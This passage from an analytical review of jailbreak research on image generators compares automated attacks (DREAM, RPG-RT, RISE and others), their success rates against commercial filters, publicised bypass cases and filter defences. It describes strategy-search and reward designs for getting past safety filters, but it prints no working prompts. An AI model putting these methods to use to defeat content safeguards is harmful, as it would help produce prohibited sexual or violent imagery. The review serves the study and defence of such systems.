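over the prompts x that the model writes. E(x), the "energy", is low when the image closely matches a description of the prohibited content and high when the prompts are too alike. The probability that the model writes x is p(x), so the second term penalises concentrating on a few favourites, and β sets how strong that penalty is. After about 300 training steps, the researchers sampled 1,024 prompts from the finished model. The published training schedule implies roughly 20,000 images along the way, if every step uses full batches.

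DREAM justifies this design by arguing that earlier methods start each search from a fresh seed and discard what they learned. That is true of attacks that optimise one prompt at a time, but FLIRT and JailFuzzer both reuse earlier successes. The table compares the three methods for sexual content. A prompt counts as a success if a detector flags at least one of its three images. The second number is the average similarity between prompts, where lower means more varied. Human-written collections score about 0.5 on this measure.

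| Target | DREAM | FLIRT | JailFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, unprotected | 92.2% / 0.50 | 91.8% / 0.77 | 72.4% / 0.56 |
| RECE (concept erasure) | 91.3% / 0.56 | 10.7% / 0.57 | 35.9% / 0.51 |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | 64.7% / 0.52 | 26.5% / 0.62 | 51.9% / 0.53 |
| Text classifier | 62.3% / 0.51 | 8.5% / 0.51 | 42.0% / 0.51 |
| Text and image filters together | 52.8% / 0.55 | 7.6% / 0.50 | not tested |

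On the unprotected model, FLIRT did as well as DREAM, though its prompts were more repetitive. DREAM did better once the model had a safeguard. However, JailFuzzer slightly outperformed DREAM against the text classifier for violence (46.4% to 42.5%). DREAM also used a language model with 27 billion parameters, ten times as many as the one in the original FLIRT experiments. The comparison shows that training on feedback can produce a very effective attack, but it doesn't isolate how much the earlier successes helped.

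The variety score compares only the prompts themselves, so DREAM's 1,024 prompts could still all exploit a single weakness.

### What the target has to return

All of these methods learn from the target's output, and targets differ in what they return. ICER would need a different reward to learn from refusals, because two of its three update rules use either the detector's score or the similarity, and a refused request provides neither.

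Chin and colleagues tested whether prompts that had worked on all four of their protected models would transfer to commercial services. On DALL·E 3, 37 of 104 nudity prompts (36%) and 17 of 50 violence prompts (34%) succeeded. These rates are high for a commercial service, but selecting prompts this way may account for them. Chin and colleagues give no figure for prompts found without the archive of earlier successes, so it is unclear whether learning from the archive helped.

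JailFuzzer relies on seeing which prompts the target blocks, but an erased model never blocks anything. JailFuzzer's researchers adapted it for such models and reported success rates of 94% on UCE and 82% on SafeGen. When the DREAM researchers tested it, they got 52% and 35%. They suggest that the lack of blocked prompts explains its weakness on these models, though differences in the detectors and prompts could also account for the gap between the two sets of results.

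RPG-RT can use both kinds of response. It doesn't rank a refusal below a harmless image, because a refusal suggests that the prompt at least asked for the prohibited content. But if the target refuses everything, there are no pairs to compare and training stops, and if it returns only harmless images, the scoring model has no prohibited examples to train on. Cao and colleagues say that neither happened in their experiments, even on commercial services. On DALL·E 3, they report that 31% of RPG-RT's images for ten nudity requests were successes, compared with 5% of SneakyPrompt's. Kharlapenko and colleagues got far lower rates when they re-ran RPG-RT and a similar method, FGPI, with a stricter judge.

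The type of safeguard also affects how well the learning carries over to other systems. Cao and colleagues trained three versions of their language model, each on a different target, and tested each version on all three.

| Trained on | Tested on Stable Diffusion's own filter | Tested on Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Tested on SLD-strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | 43% | 52% | 24% |
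| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6% | 97% | 55% |
| SLD-strong | 4% | 77% | 77% |

Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SLD-strong always return an image, and experience attacking one helped against the other. That experience barely helped against the filter, where most older attacks succeeded about 15% of the time. This is probably because a model with suppressed content has to be pushed into drawing it, while a filter blocks images that show the content too obviously, so tactics that work on such a model backfire against a filter, and vice versa. Experience gained against the filter carried over better, with success rates of 52% and 24% on the two models.

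All four targets in the archive experiment were models with suppressed content that always return an image. The experiment is good evidence that past successes help a tester find more jailbreaks on such models, but much of what the tester learns from them might not apply to a filtered service.

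## Tests on current commercial services

Kharlapenko and colleagues at the AI security company White Circle tested attacks on filtered commercial services in an audit published in September 2026. They reran older attacks and built a new one, RISE. Their main targets were OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2.

These are no longer their makers' newest image models. OpenAI has retired DALL·E 3, and Willison reported on 8 September in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that the company had released two successors to GPT-Image-2. Google released Nano Banana 2.1 in October, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌深夜偷袭OpenAI！白菜价打赢Pro* (新智元, 2026).

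Most of the audit concerns female nudity, because all the main targets prohibit it and reviewers agree about it more often than about other content.

### Older attacks on DALL·E 3

Kharlapenko and colleagues first reran three older attacks on open models to check that their versions worked, and then ran them on DALL·E 3.

| Attack | Originally reported, open model | Rerun, open model | Rerun, DALL·E 3 |
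|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| PGJ | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| MacPrompt | 96% | 92% | 0% |

On DALL·E 3, neither the attacks' own judges nor human reviewers found any successes. The requests came mostly from a collection of about 200, and zero successes in 200 attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 1.5%. The results on open models make a faulty reproduction unlikely. Too few attempts probably isn't the reason either, since MacPrompt averaged about 30 target calls per request in the reruns. These attacks start a new search for each request, so they never had a first success to build on.

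The team also tested prompts from two other attacks without rerunning the searches that had produced them. DREAM's researchers had released prompts written against Stable Diffusion 1.5 with filters. The team tried 2,048 of these, and Gemini judged 0.8% successful on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2. Prompts from GhostPrompt, an earlier version of OptJail, had a 0% success rate on DALL·E 3, although Chen and colleagues had reported that 84% of theirs passed. Their figure included every prompt that passed, whether or not the resulting image was prohibited, and OpenAI may have changed the service between the two tests.

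### Tightening one threshold

DALL·E 3 differs from an open model in so many ways that testing it cannot show why an attack fails. The team therefore built a test system from an open image model, FLUX.2, and OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores sexual content. The system blocks anything that scores at or above a set threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter.

Kharlapenko and colleagues used this system to test the curiosity-driven method and FGPI, which both train a language model to write attack prompts. FGPI, introduced by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration*, is built around a vision-language model that analyzes each prompt together with its image. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained the attackers with the threshold at 0.85, then tested them at 0.85 and 0.05 with the same image model. The figures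 are shares of images that Gemini classified as violations.

| Attacker | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| FGPI, original reward | 2.9% | 0% |
| FGPI, Gemini as reward | 8.3% | 0% |
| Curiosity-driven, Gemini as reward | 13.0% | 0% |

Changing the threshold to 0.05 stopped all three attackers. If everything a single change fixes counts as one weakness, they had found only one, however many prompts they wrote. The change might be impractical for a real service because it would probably block many harmless pictures too, though the paper gives no figure for these.

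Training directly against the strict filter also failed, because too few attempts succeeded. FGPI begins by collecting examples, and the team gave it 312 scene descriptions to start from. At the lenient threshold, 1,444 target calls produced 51 images that Gemini counted as violations. At the strict threshold, 1,550 calls produced 3, and at that rate collecting 51 would take about 26,000 calls. The team attributes most of the strict setting's few successes to the human-written starting material.

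RPG-RT can start training without any successes because it learns from which of two failed prompts came closer. On DALL·E 3, it produced a few violations when Gemini supplied the reward. But the researchers read its successful prompts and found mostly repeated or lightly recombined pieces of its human-written seeds. Its prompts from the same seed had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for RISE's prompts from the same scene description.

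RPG-RT had no successes when the team replaced its seeds with simpler ones, whether more or less explicit. This suggests that its results on DALL·E 3 depended on what people already knew about getting past filters, and that the training added little. Similar wording is weaker evidence of this, since a small change might be what gets a prompt through.

### Searching over strategies

RISE searches for strategies instead of individual prompts. A language model altered to rarely refuse writes prompts from a strategy and a short scene description. Gemini scores each prompt's three images from 0 to 1 against written criteria, and the best score becomes the prompt's score.

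The search runs 16 separate populations of strategies. In each one, the program picks a parent strategy, and the language model rewrites it after seeing its recent prompts, their scores and Gemini's reasons. The chance of picking a strategy is proportional to

w = σ(10(F − m)) / (1 + n).

Here F is the strategy's fitness, m is the median fitness, n is how often the program has already picked that strategy, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An unused strategy with median fitness has a weight of 0.5. One that is 0.2 above the median starts with a weight of 0.88, which falls to 0.22 after the program has picked it three times. The formula therefore favours strategies that have done well but makes the program less likely to keep picking the same few.

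A strategy's fitness is the average score of its three best prompts, so a strategy that usually fails but occasionally works very well can still rank high, which matters when successes are rare. In a smaller test on the strict local system, averaging over all prompts instead of the best five cut the success rate from 2.87% to 0.92%.

After 2,500 target calls, the program takes the five best strategies and stops changing them. It then uses another 1,500 calls on prompts written from those five, giving more calls to the ones that keep scoring well. The table shows the results for nudity as shares of prompts.

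| Service | Stage | Success by Gemini | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Search | 11.84% | 5.16% |
| DALL·E 3 | Best five strategies | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Search | 10.28% | 5.72% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Best five strategies | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | Search | 2.32% | 1.52% |
| GPT-Image-2 | Best five strategies | 5.06% | 3.27% |

The confirmed rate rose on all three services, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6. The paper gives no margins of error, but the call budgets imply about 830 prompts in the first stage and 500 in the second. On DALL·E 3, confirmed jailbreaks therefore rose from about 43 in the first stage to 67 in the second, and chance is unlikely to explain such a large increase in the rate. On GPT-Image-2, the counts were only about 13 and 16. If the prompts were independent, the 95% intervals for GPT-Image-2's rates would be roughly 0.9% to 2.7%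 and 2.0% to 5.1%, which overlap. The real uncertainty is larger, because all the second-stage prompts come from at most five strategies.

### How much of the rise is selection

The first-stage rate includes every strategy the search tried, while the second-stage rate includes only the best, so the rate would rise even if the program learned nothing new after the first stage.

Suppose a search tries 100 strategies equally often. Ninety of them succeed 3% of the time and ten succeed 25% of the time, so the overall rate is 5.2%. A tester who then used only those ten would succeed 25% of the time. Picking the best five from noisy scores would include some of the weaker ones, but if only two or three of the five were good, the rate would still be 12% to 16%. Selection alone could easily produce the rise on DALL·E 3 from 5.16% to 13.33%.

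Earlier successes are still useful, because the tester needs them to know which strategies to keep. The second-stage rate comes from new prompts, so it isn't just luck carried over from the first stage. But the benefit comes from using known strategies more often, which may produce many more jailbreaks without exposing another weakness.

Selection may not be the whole explanation, either. During the second stage, a language model uses a record of each strategy's high- and low-scoring scenes to propose new scenes, which may drift towards those that the service handles badly. The researchers could have separated the two effects by running the best five strategies on unchanged scenes, or five random strategies with the same adaptation, but they report neither test.

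Some of the audit's smaller tests on the strict local system provide more direct evidence of learning. The 16 populations normally exchange strategies occasionally. Without the exchange, the success rate fell from 2.87% to 0.56%. This is the audit's nearest counterpart to switching off ICER's archive, and it suggests that strategies developed in one part of a search help another part, even against a strict filter. But each population still had its own history, and the exchange deliberately leaves out the best strategy, so the test doesn't isolate how much earlier successes help.

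Existing prompts helped much less. With only the written criteria and no scene descriptions, RISE succeeded 0.20% of the time. Adding a library of outside prompts raised this to 0.50%.

RISE also depends on human knowledge more than the paper suggests. Kharlapenko and colleagues describe the criteria and scene descriptions as the only human input, but the search also starts from a short general strategy and follows written guidelines on what kinds of variation to explore. When the team reduced these to a bare instruction, the success rate fell from 3.67% to 0.3%. The guidelines probably reflect what people had learned from earlier jailbreaks. If so, RISE had some of the benefit of past successes before its first call to the target.

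### Longer searches and training on past prompts

If each success made the next one easier to find, a longer search should have a higher success rate. The team tested this on the strict local system, using Gemini's verdicts. Three searches of 2,500 target calls had an average success rate of 4.75%, with a standard deviation of 0.41 percentage points. Two searches of 10,000 calls had rates of 4.58% and 5.57%.

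Four times the budget produced about four times as many successful prompts, roughly what four separate short searches would have produced. These averages over whole runs could hide some late improvement. But if the first quarter of each long run matched the short runs, the remaining three quarters succeeded about 4.5% of the time in one run and 5.8% in the other. RISE seems to learn most of what it can within the first few thousand calls. The researchers say later changes mainly refine ideas the search had already produced, or fit them too closely to particular prompts that scored well.

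However, a second prompt-writing model, which White Circle had trained privately, succeeded 3.91% of the time with 5,000 calls and 5.49% with 10,000. These appear to be single runs, and two runs of the public model with identical settings differed by a percentage point, so the increase may be due to chance.

The researchers also tried storing the experience in the prompt writer's weights by training it on data from a search of 10,000 calls and another 1,500 calls with fixed strategies. One method trained it to imitate only the high-scoring prompts. The other ranked prompts against each other, so the prompt writer also learned from failures.

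| Prompt writer and test system | Untrained | Trained on high scorers only | Trained on ranked prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, local system | 4.58% and 5.57% | 4.03% | 3.40% |
| Private model, local system | 3.91% | 4.75% | 6.82% |
| Private model, DALL·E 3 | 6.19% | not reported | 5.35% |

Training didn't help the public model, though its untrained runs had twice the budget of the trained ones. The private model improved clearly only when it learned from ranked prompts. Imitating past successes made little difference, so knowing what had failed may have been just as important as knowing what had worked.

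The improvement learned on the local system didn't carry over to DALL·E 3, where the rate fell from 6.19% to 5.35%. That difference is only about seven prompts out of 830 and could easily be chance, but a gain as large as the local one would probably have shown up. Similarly, RPG-RT's training on models with suppressed content had barely helped against a filter.

### Studies that report much higher rates

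Other studies report that attacks on commercial services succeed far more often. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) tested five strategies that ordinary users could apply by hand. On Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, the strategies succeeded between 49.33% and 74.00% of the time. The study's top success rate, 74.47%, came from an open version of Stable Diffusion, with Q16 as the judge and only the best of four images per prompt counted. The same strategy scored 54.95% with one image per prompt.

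Wen and colleagues tested their attack, CRACK, on DALL·E 3. The attack was motivated by their geometric account of several filters at once. One language model rewrites the prompt, another estimates which kind of filter would block it, and a third evaluates whether the revision is an improvement. New searches on DALL·E 3 succeeded for 39% to 49% of requests. When the researchers resubmitted the successful prompts, only 22% to 25% worked again. They also list Midjourney as a target, but the main paper gives no figures for it.

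The table sets these results beside the audit's. It also includes the DALL·E 3 result that Cao and colleagues reported for RPG-RT.

| Study | Target | Content | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | Nudity | Gemini, then people | Prompts, best of three images | 5% to 13% |
| Wen and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | Sexual | NudeNet | Final prompts after a search | 39% |
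| Wen and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | Mixed | Q16 | Final prompts after a search | 44% and 49% |
| Cao and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | Nudity | Automated detectors | Images for ten requests | 31% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Gemini, Sora, Grok, Qwen | Mixed | Safety checkers and inspection | Attempts, 150 per strategy | 49% to 74% |

Success rates depend heavily on the kind of content. Kharlapenko and colleagues also ran RISE on four other categories and estimated the rates from Gemini's verdicts, correcting for Gemini's errors.

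| Content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

On DALL·E 3 alone, the rate ranges from about 1% to 33% across categories, although the team had to use a different prompt-writing model for two of them. A study that tests a mix of requests could therefore report a much higher rate than one that tests only nudity requests, even if its attack is no better.

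Results also vary widely between services. During its search stage, RISE had a confirmed rate of 40.1% for nudity on Leonardo.ai, compared with 5.16% on DALL·E 3. Mustafa and colleagues give little more than the names of the four services they tested, so readers can't tell how strict those versions were.

The judge also explains part of the gap, particularly for the mixed requests. In the audit's labelled images of graphic violence from DALL·E 3, Q16 caught every real violation, but only 24% of the images it flagged were violations. If the same share of its flags were correct in CRACK's test, the 49% would fall to about 12%. False flags can't explain the 39% for sexual content as easily, because about two thirds of the images NudeNet flagged in the audit's DALL·E 3 nudity set were real violations.

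The denominator probably matters more for that figure. RISE's rate is calculated over every prompt it tried, including failures, whereas CRACK's is calculated over only the final prompt for each request. On Stable Diffusion, CRACK used about six queries per request. If it also used six on DALL·E 3, and each had the same independent chance of success, a 39% success rate per request would be about 8% per query. Reducing the 39% by a third first, to account for NudeNet's errors, would make it about 5%. RISE's best stage on DALL·E 3, converted in the same way from three images per prompt to one, also comes to about 5%. The match is partly luck because the assumptions are so rough, but it shows that 39% and 13% could come from attacks of similar strength.

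Wen and colleagues also ran SneakyPrompt on DALL·E 3 and report that it succeeded for 21% of requests, but in the audit it succeeded for none. Both teams used NudeNet, counted results per request, and took their requests from a collection called NSFW-200, though they credit it to different papers. The service may have changed between the tests, or the teams may have set up the attack or the detector differently. Wen and colleagues don't give the dates of their tests, and nobody can rerun either team's test because OpenAI has retired DALL·E 3.

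The papers that report high success rates also contain errors, which is another reason for caution. CRACK reports one Stable Diffusion result as 66.35% in the text and 76.35% in the table. In the low-effort study, four of the twenty success rates on the services are impossible with 150 attempts. A rate of 62.33%, for example, would require 93.5 successes. The study also reports an average of 35.54% for one strategy on Stable Diffusion, but the three figures behind it average 45.53%.

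Mustafa and colleagues also don't report how often the services accepted the unaltered requests, so it is hard to tell how much the strategies increased acceptance. They publish no written criteria for what counted as a violation, while the audit excluded borderline images. Their results are still a useful warning that people may get questionable pictures from these services without much skill, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the services produce content that clearly breaks the rules.

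### Weaknesses of the audit

An AI security company carried out the audit, and it has a commercial interest in showing that services are vulnerable and that its own method finds vulnerabilities that other methods miss. The paper also doesn't mention whether its in-house reviewers knew which attack had produced each image.

The team reproduced the older attacks as best it could. It used the public code for SneakyPrompt and RPG-RT but had to rebuild MacPrompt and FGPI from their published descriptions. For PGJ and MacPrompt, it had to replace the language models that rewrite prompts, because the original ones now refuse. Cao and colleagues hadn't released the ten requests behind their DALL·E 3 result, so the audit used 33 others. Its longest RPG-RT run made about 5,000 target calls over five rounds of training, while the original method ran for ten rounds. RISE used fewer calls, 4,000 on each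 main service, but RPG-RT might have improved with the full training.

RISE also benefited from extensive tuning. The team chose RISE's settings using its strict local system, a system it had picked for behaving like the hardest commercial services. The older attacks mostly kept settings that their designers had chosen for easier targets. Nearly all the direct comparisons concern nudity on DALL·E 3, so they provide little evidence of how the older attacks would do on the two newer services or with other content.

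The attacks also had slightly different tasks. SneakyPrompt and MacPrompt have to produce the particular image that a blocked request describes, while RISE can use any scene that meets the written criteria for a violation. In its second stage, RISE can also move towards scenes that have worked before. This freedom is reasonable in a search for prohibited images, but it makes success easier. A fairer comparison would give RISE the same fixed requests as the older attacks, or let the older attacks choose their own scenes.

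## What happens after a jailbreak is fixed

Repairs offer another way to test whether one jailbreak leads to others, since jailbreaks that a single repair stops probably share a weakness. If testers soon jailbreak the repaired service, the repair may have been too narrow, or they may have found a different existing weakness. Older attacks fail on current commercial services, but their failure doesn't show which repairs stopped them.

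### Ways to respond

The quickest response is to block the prompt itself. This rarely affects harmless requests, but a prompt that differs enough from the blocked one will still work. A provider can also retrain a filter on the jailbreak and others like it, which should stop similar prompts but may also block harmless ones that resemble them. Or the provider can change the image model to draw something safe even when no filter recognises the request, though this may make harmless pictures worse.

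Suspending accounts that keep probing doesn't fix any vulnerabilities, but it limits how many calls a tester can make to the target system. RISE and RPG-RT both need thousands of calls, so strict limits would force anyone using either attack to spread the calls over many accounts. Such limits would do little to stop someone who copies a working prompt from a website. In its image system cards, OpenAI describes suspending accounts only under biological risks, in some cases of ongoing misuse.

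### Mindgard's reports on ChatGPT

In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had obtained violent and sexualised images from ChatGPT by slightly changing a widely shared humorous prompt. The changed prompt didn't explicitly ask for such images. *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (The News International, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response: "After investigating this trend, we've introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt."

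The researchers replied that small changes to prompts could still mislead the system, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the BBC story, adds that they found these prompt variations after OpenAI had made its changes.

There is good evidence for the original jailbreak. The BBC reviewed examples of the images, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT*, and OpenAI's statement implies that the problem was real enough to need new safeguards. The only evidence for what happened next is Mindgard's own account, and Mindgard has a commercial interest in showing that safeguards fail. The press accounts don't include the number of attempts, the share that succeeded or a comparison between the later images and the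 first ones. OpenAI's statement also doesn't include any measurement of how well the new safeguards work.

Both could be right. A repair that cut a prompt's success rate from 50% to 2% would be a large improvement, but a tester could still get past it by repeating the prompt many times.

Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a similar, earlier case. The company found a way to get sexualised images of real and fictitious people on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published its findings on 19 February. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but that Mindgard altered the prompt and again got images it considered worrying.

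In that case the first success clearly helped with the second, because the second prompt was an edited copy of the first. But for the same reason, both prompts probably exploited the same weakness, which the repair had only partly fixed. The provider would then have learned that its repair was incomplete, not that the filter had another weakness.

The June jailbreak used a separate technique. Whatever OpenAI changed after the first report evidently didn't stop it, so the two jailbreaks may well have exploited different weaknesses. It is unclear whether the first helped Mindgard's researchers find the second.

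### The same prompt on Grok

A month later, Mindgard reported that the jailbreak also worked on SpaceXAI's chatbot, Grok. According to Axios's *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Mindgard supplied a video demonstration, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios journalists tried the prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. SpaceXAI didn't comment.

These accounts are compatible, because a prompt that works only occasionally can easily fail many times in a row. If Mindgard is right, this is a case of transfer, and OpenAI's fix did not help users of another company's service that had the same problem.

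After the social media company X announced new curbs on Grok's public output, nine reporters tested whether the chatbot would still make sexualised images of people who hadn't consented. Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and for 29 of 43 (67%) five days later. According to Malwarebytes, systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts.

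The drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance because the samples were so small. Both rounds took place after the announcement, so we can't tell from them how much the curbs had helped. The curbs applied to Grok's public output and may have left private conversations with the chatbot largely unchanged. Reporters who openly describe what they want also aren't jailbreaking a service in the strict sense. The test is better evidence that a company can announce a fix while one route to the same images stays open.

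### The Brennan Center's repeat tests

The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, ran a more useful comparison. It asked six image generators for fake election material in spring 2026 and repeated the prompts in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company showed real safety improvements.

These tests measure how readily image-generation services produce election disinformation. The researchers mostly asked for it directly, and some services may not prohibit it, so many of the resulting images don't count as jailbreaks. But the tests also record refusals, which reports of a single bypass usually leave out.

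The table shows the main changes described in Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The other three services changed little.

| Service | Spring | October |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes | Made cartoons instead |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
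| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Made more realistic images with only an invisible watermark |

ChatGPT also became more consistent. In the spring, the slower version refused to make a fake government memo without a label marking it as fictional, while the faster version removed the label on request. Fixing one version can therefore leave the same vulnerability in another. In October, the slower version refused entirely and the faster one drew a cartoon of the memo, so OpenAI seems to have fixed the vulnerability in both.

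The cause of ChatGPT's improvement is uncertain. OpenAI released new image models in September, so the spring and October tests probably compared different models as well as different rules. The improvement may also have been narrow. Less than a week after Ahmed's article, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new image generator produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's new generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders. The Brennan prompts concerned election fraud, so OpenAI may have tightened its rules for that subject but not for related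 ones. It is also possible that NewsGuard tested a newer model.

By contrast, Meta AI refused a jailbreak attempt in April, but an attempt succeeded in October. With one result from each month, the difference could be due to chance. If the change is real, a service can lose a protection it once had, and a jailbreak found after a repair may exploit an old weakness that a later update reopened.

In the spring tests, Runway, an image and video service, partly refused a request for a scene of ballot tampering. It drew the scene but left out the detail that made it incriminating. The researchers then uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini, which added the detail.

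### Two older cases at Microsoft

In January 2024 the technology news site 404 Media traced sexualised fake images of the singer Taylor Swift to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft's image tool Designer, among others. A few days later it reported that Microsoft had changed the tool and that the group's known prompts no longer worked. Microsoft said that it could not reproduce the explicit images and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters, but had strengthened its text filtering as a precaution. The two companies agree that the text filter became stricter but disagree on whether there was a jailbreak to fix. Neither measured how many other prompts the change stopped.

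A year later, Microsoft took legal action against people rather than blocking prompts. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, it accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of using stolen customer credentials to access AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. According to Microsoft, the group altered what the services could do and resold access, along with instructions for making prohibited images such as intimate pictures of celebrities. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and in February the company named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

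Legal action of this kind can stop a supplier without fixing any vulnerability in a filter. The case also shows a limit of account suspensions, because anyone using stolen credentials looks like a legitimate customer to the provider.

### Why case reports can't settle the question

People who try to get past a repair and fail rarely publish anything. Suppose 50 people try, each with an independent 5% chance of succeeding. There is a 92% chance that at least one will succeed, and the public will probably hear only from that person, whose accurate report would make a fairly strong repair look worthless.

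According to InternetUA, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, described the contest to the BBC as a game of cat and mouse in which each tightening leads to new workarounds. Published cases fit this description, but they would also fit it if most fixes held and only the failures were reported.

A new bypass may also be unrelated to the old one. Another tester might have found it without knowing about the first, or it might have appeared because the provider changed something else. Distinguishing these possibilities would require comparing two similar groups of testers on the repaired service, one that had seen the original jailbreak and one that had not, with the same number of target calls for each group. None of the cases above includes anything close to this comparison.

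### Training a filter on known jailbreaks

Laboratory experiments can measure how a fix affects jailbreaks the defender has never seen. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a small filter on prompts from two collections of attacks and tested it on other collections.

Stable Diffusion's text encoder adds an end marker to each prompt, and the marker's embedding summarises the whole prompt. The filter is a three-layer neural network that reads this summary and returns a safety score p between 0 and 1. A prompt passes if p is above 0.5. The researchers used three sources of examples:

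- 9,275 harmless image captions;
- 8,585 requests for prohibited content in ordinary language, many of them worded indirectly;
- 2,000 jailbreaks from MMA-Diffusion, which mostly look like meaningless strings of words and symbols.

They used about 80% of these for training, which minimised

L = −(average of log p over harmless prompts) − (average of log(1 − p) over prohibited ones).

Each average has equal weight, so the filter can't do well by simply passing or blocking everything.

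The trained filter let through 1.34% to 5.48% of the jailbreaks in ordinary language and at most 1.12% of the symbol-based ones, even when they came from attacks that were not in the training data. Commercial text filters let through 2.06% to 99.16%.

When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it searches for words to remove until the prompt scores as safe while keeping some of its original meaning. It then generates an image from the remaining words instead of refusing. Qi and colleagues measured how much prohibited content this eliminated, and reported ranges across different collections of prompts.

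| Content | Kinds of attack in the training data | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 86.61% to 93.32% | 81.71% to 88.52% |
| Other prohibited content | 96.22% | 92.98% to 94.79% |

Protection fell by only about five percentage points for sexual content and by one to three points for other content. This is some of the best evidence that learning from known jailbreaks can fix vulnerabilities nobody has reported yet.

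But the new attacks belonged to the same two broad families as the training examples, ordinary language and strange strings of symbols. Qi and colleagues' measurements suggest that this similarity matters a great deal. They compared the prompts' embeddings using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how different two collections are, with 0 for identical ones. The distance from the harmless captions was 0.496 for the ordinary-language attacks and 0.993 for the symbol-based attacks. The two families of attack were even further from each other, at 1.000.

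Jailbreaks therefore don't form a single group in this space. A filter trained only on symbol-based attacks would probably miss the others, because they resemble harmless captions more than the attacks in its training data. A provider that repairs its filter after a jailbreak from one family can likewise expect some protection against that family, but perhaps none against the other.

It is also unclear how much of the protection came from learning about jailbreaks. The second training collection includes both openly explicit and disguised requests, and all the harmless examples are captions, which are written in a different style from most prompts. The filter may partly have learned to recognise prohibited subjects or to tell captions from prompts. Training the same network on only the openly prohibited requests would separate the first effect from what the jailbreaks added.

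Qi and colleagues report that SafeGuider generated an image for 100% of harmless prompts. But it always generates an image, even when it flags the prompt, so this figure doesn't measure how often it flags harmless prompts. When it does, the user would get an image with part of the request missing, which is probably less annoying than a refusal but is still an error. Its false alarm rate could also be higher on real users' prompts than on captions.

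### Changing the model, and attackers who adapt

Retraining the image model may not stop even the attack it was retrained on. AdvUnlearn, a form of concept erasure that trains against adversarial prompts, was the hardest of Chin and colleagues' four models to jailbreak. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that when researchers retrained it with data from a newer kind of attack, that attack still succeeded 17% of the time for nudity and 23% for violence. The researchers were promoting a rival defence, so they had less reason than its designers did to make AdvUnlearn perform well.

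Old jailbreaks are also a lenient test of a new defence, because nobody designed them to beat it. *PromptSafe* (2025) tested a defence that adds a learned component to risky prompts. The defence lowered the share of unsafe images for 200 prompts from two existing jailbreak methods. When the researchers let an attacker with full knowledge of the defence optimise against it, the unsafe share rose to 9.13%. That attacker had much more than black-box access, so the figure is closer to a worst case than to what ordinary users could achieve.

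Attackers don't always succeed in adapting to a fix. The defence in *AEGIS* identifies the parts of the image model that bring prohibited meaning into the image and adjusts their activity during generation. The researchers report that when an attacker with full access optimised prompts to avoid triggering the adjustment, the prompts didn't produce unsafe images. They conclude that an attacker can't avoid those parts and still get the prohibited content. If that holds against other attackers, this kind of repair would fix many vulnerabilities at once.

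A more striking example comes from the neighbouring field of prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in material that an AI system reads, hoping the system will obey them. *SecPO* (2026) trained a model to resist hidden instructions in text, then tested it on instructions written over images, using an attack that repeatedly revises its wording. The attack's success rate was 0% for all three of its goals, compared with 77% to 100% for the undefended model and one with an earlier defence. On harmless questions about documents, the model scored 95.2% with the new defence and 96.0% without it.

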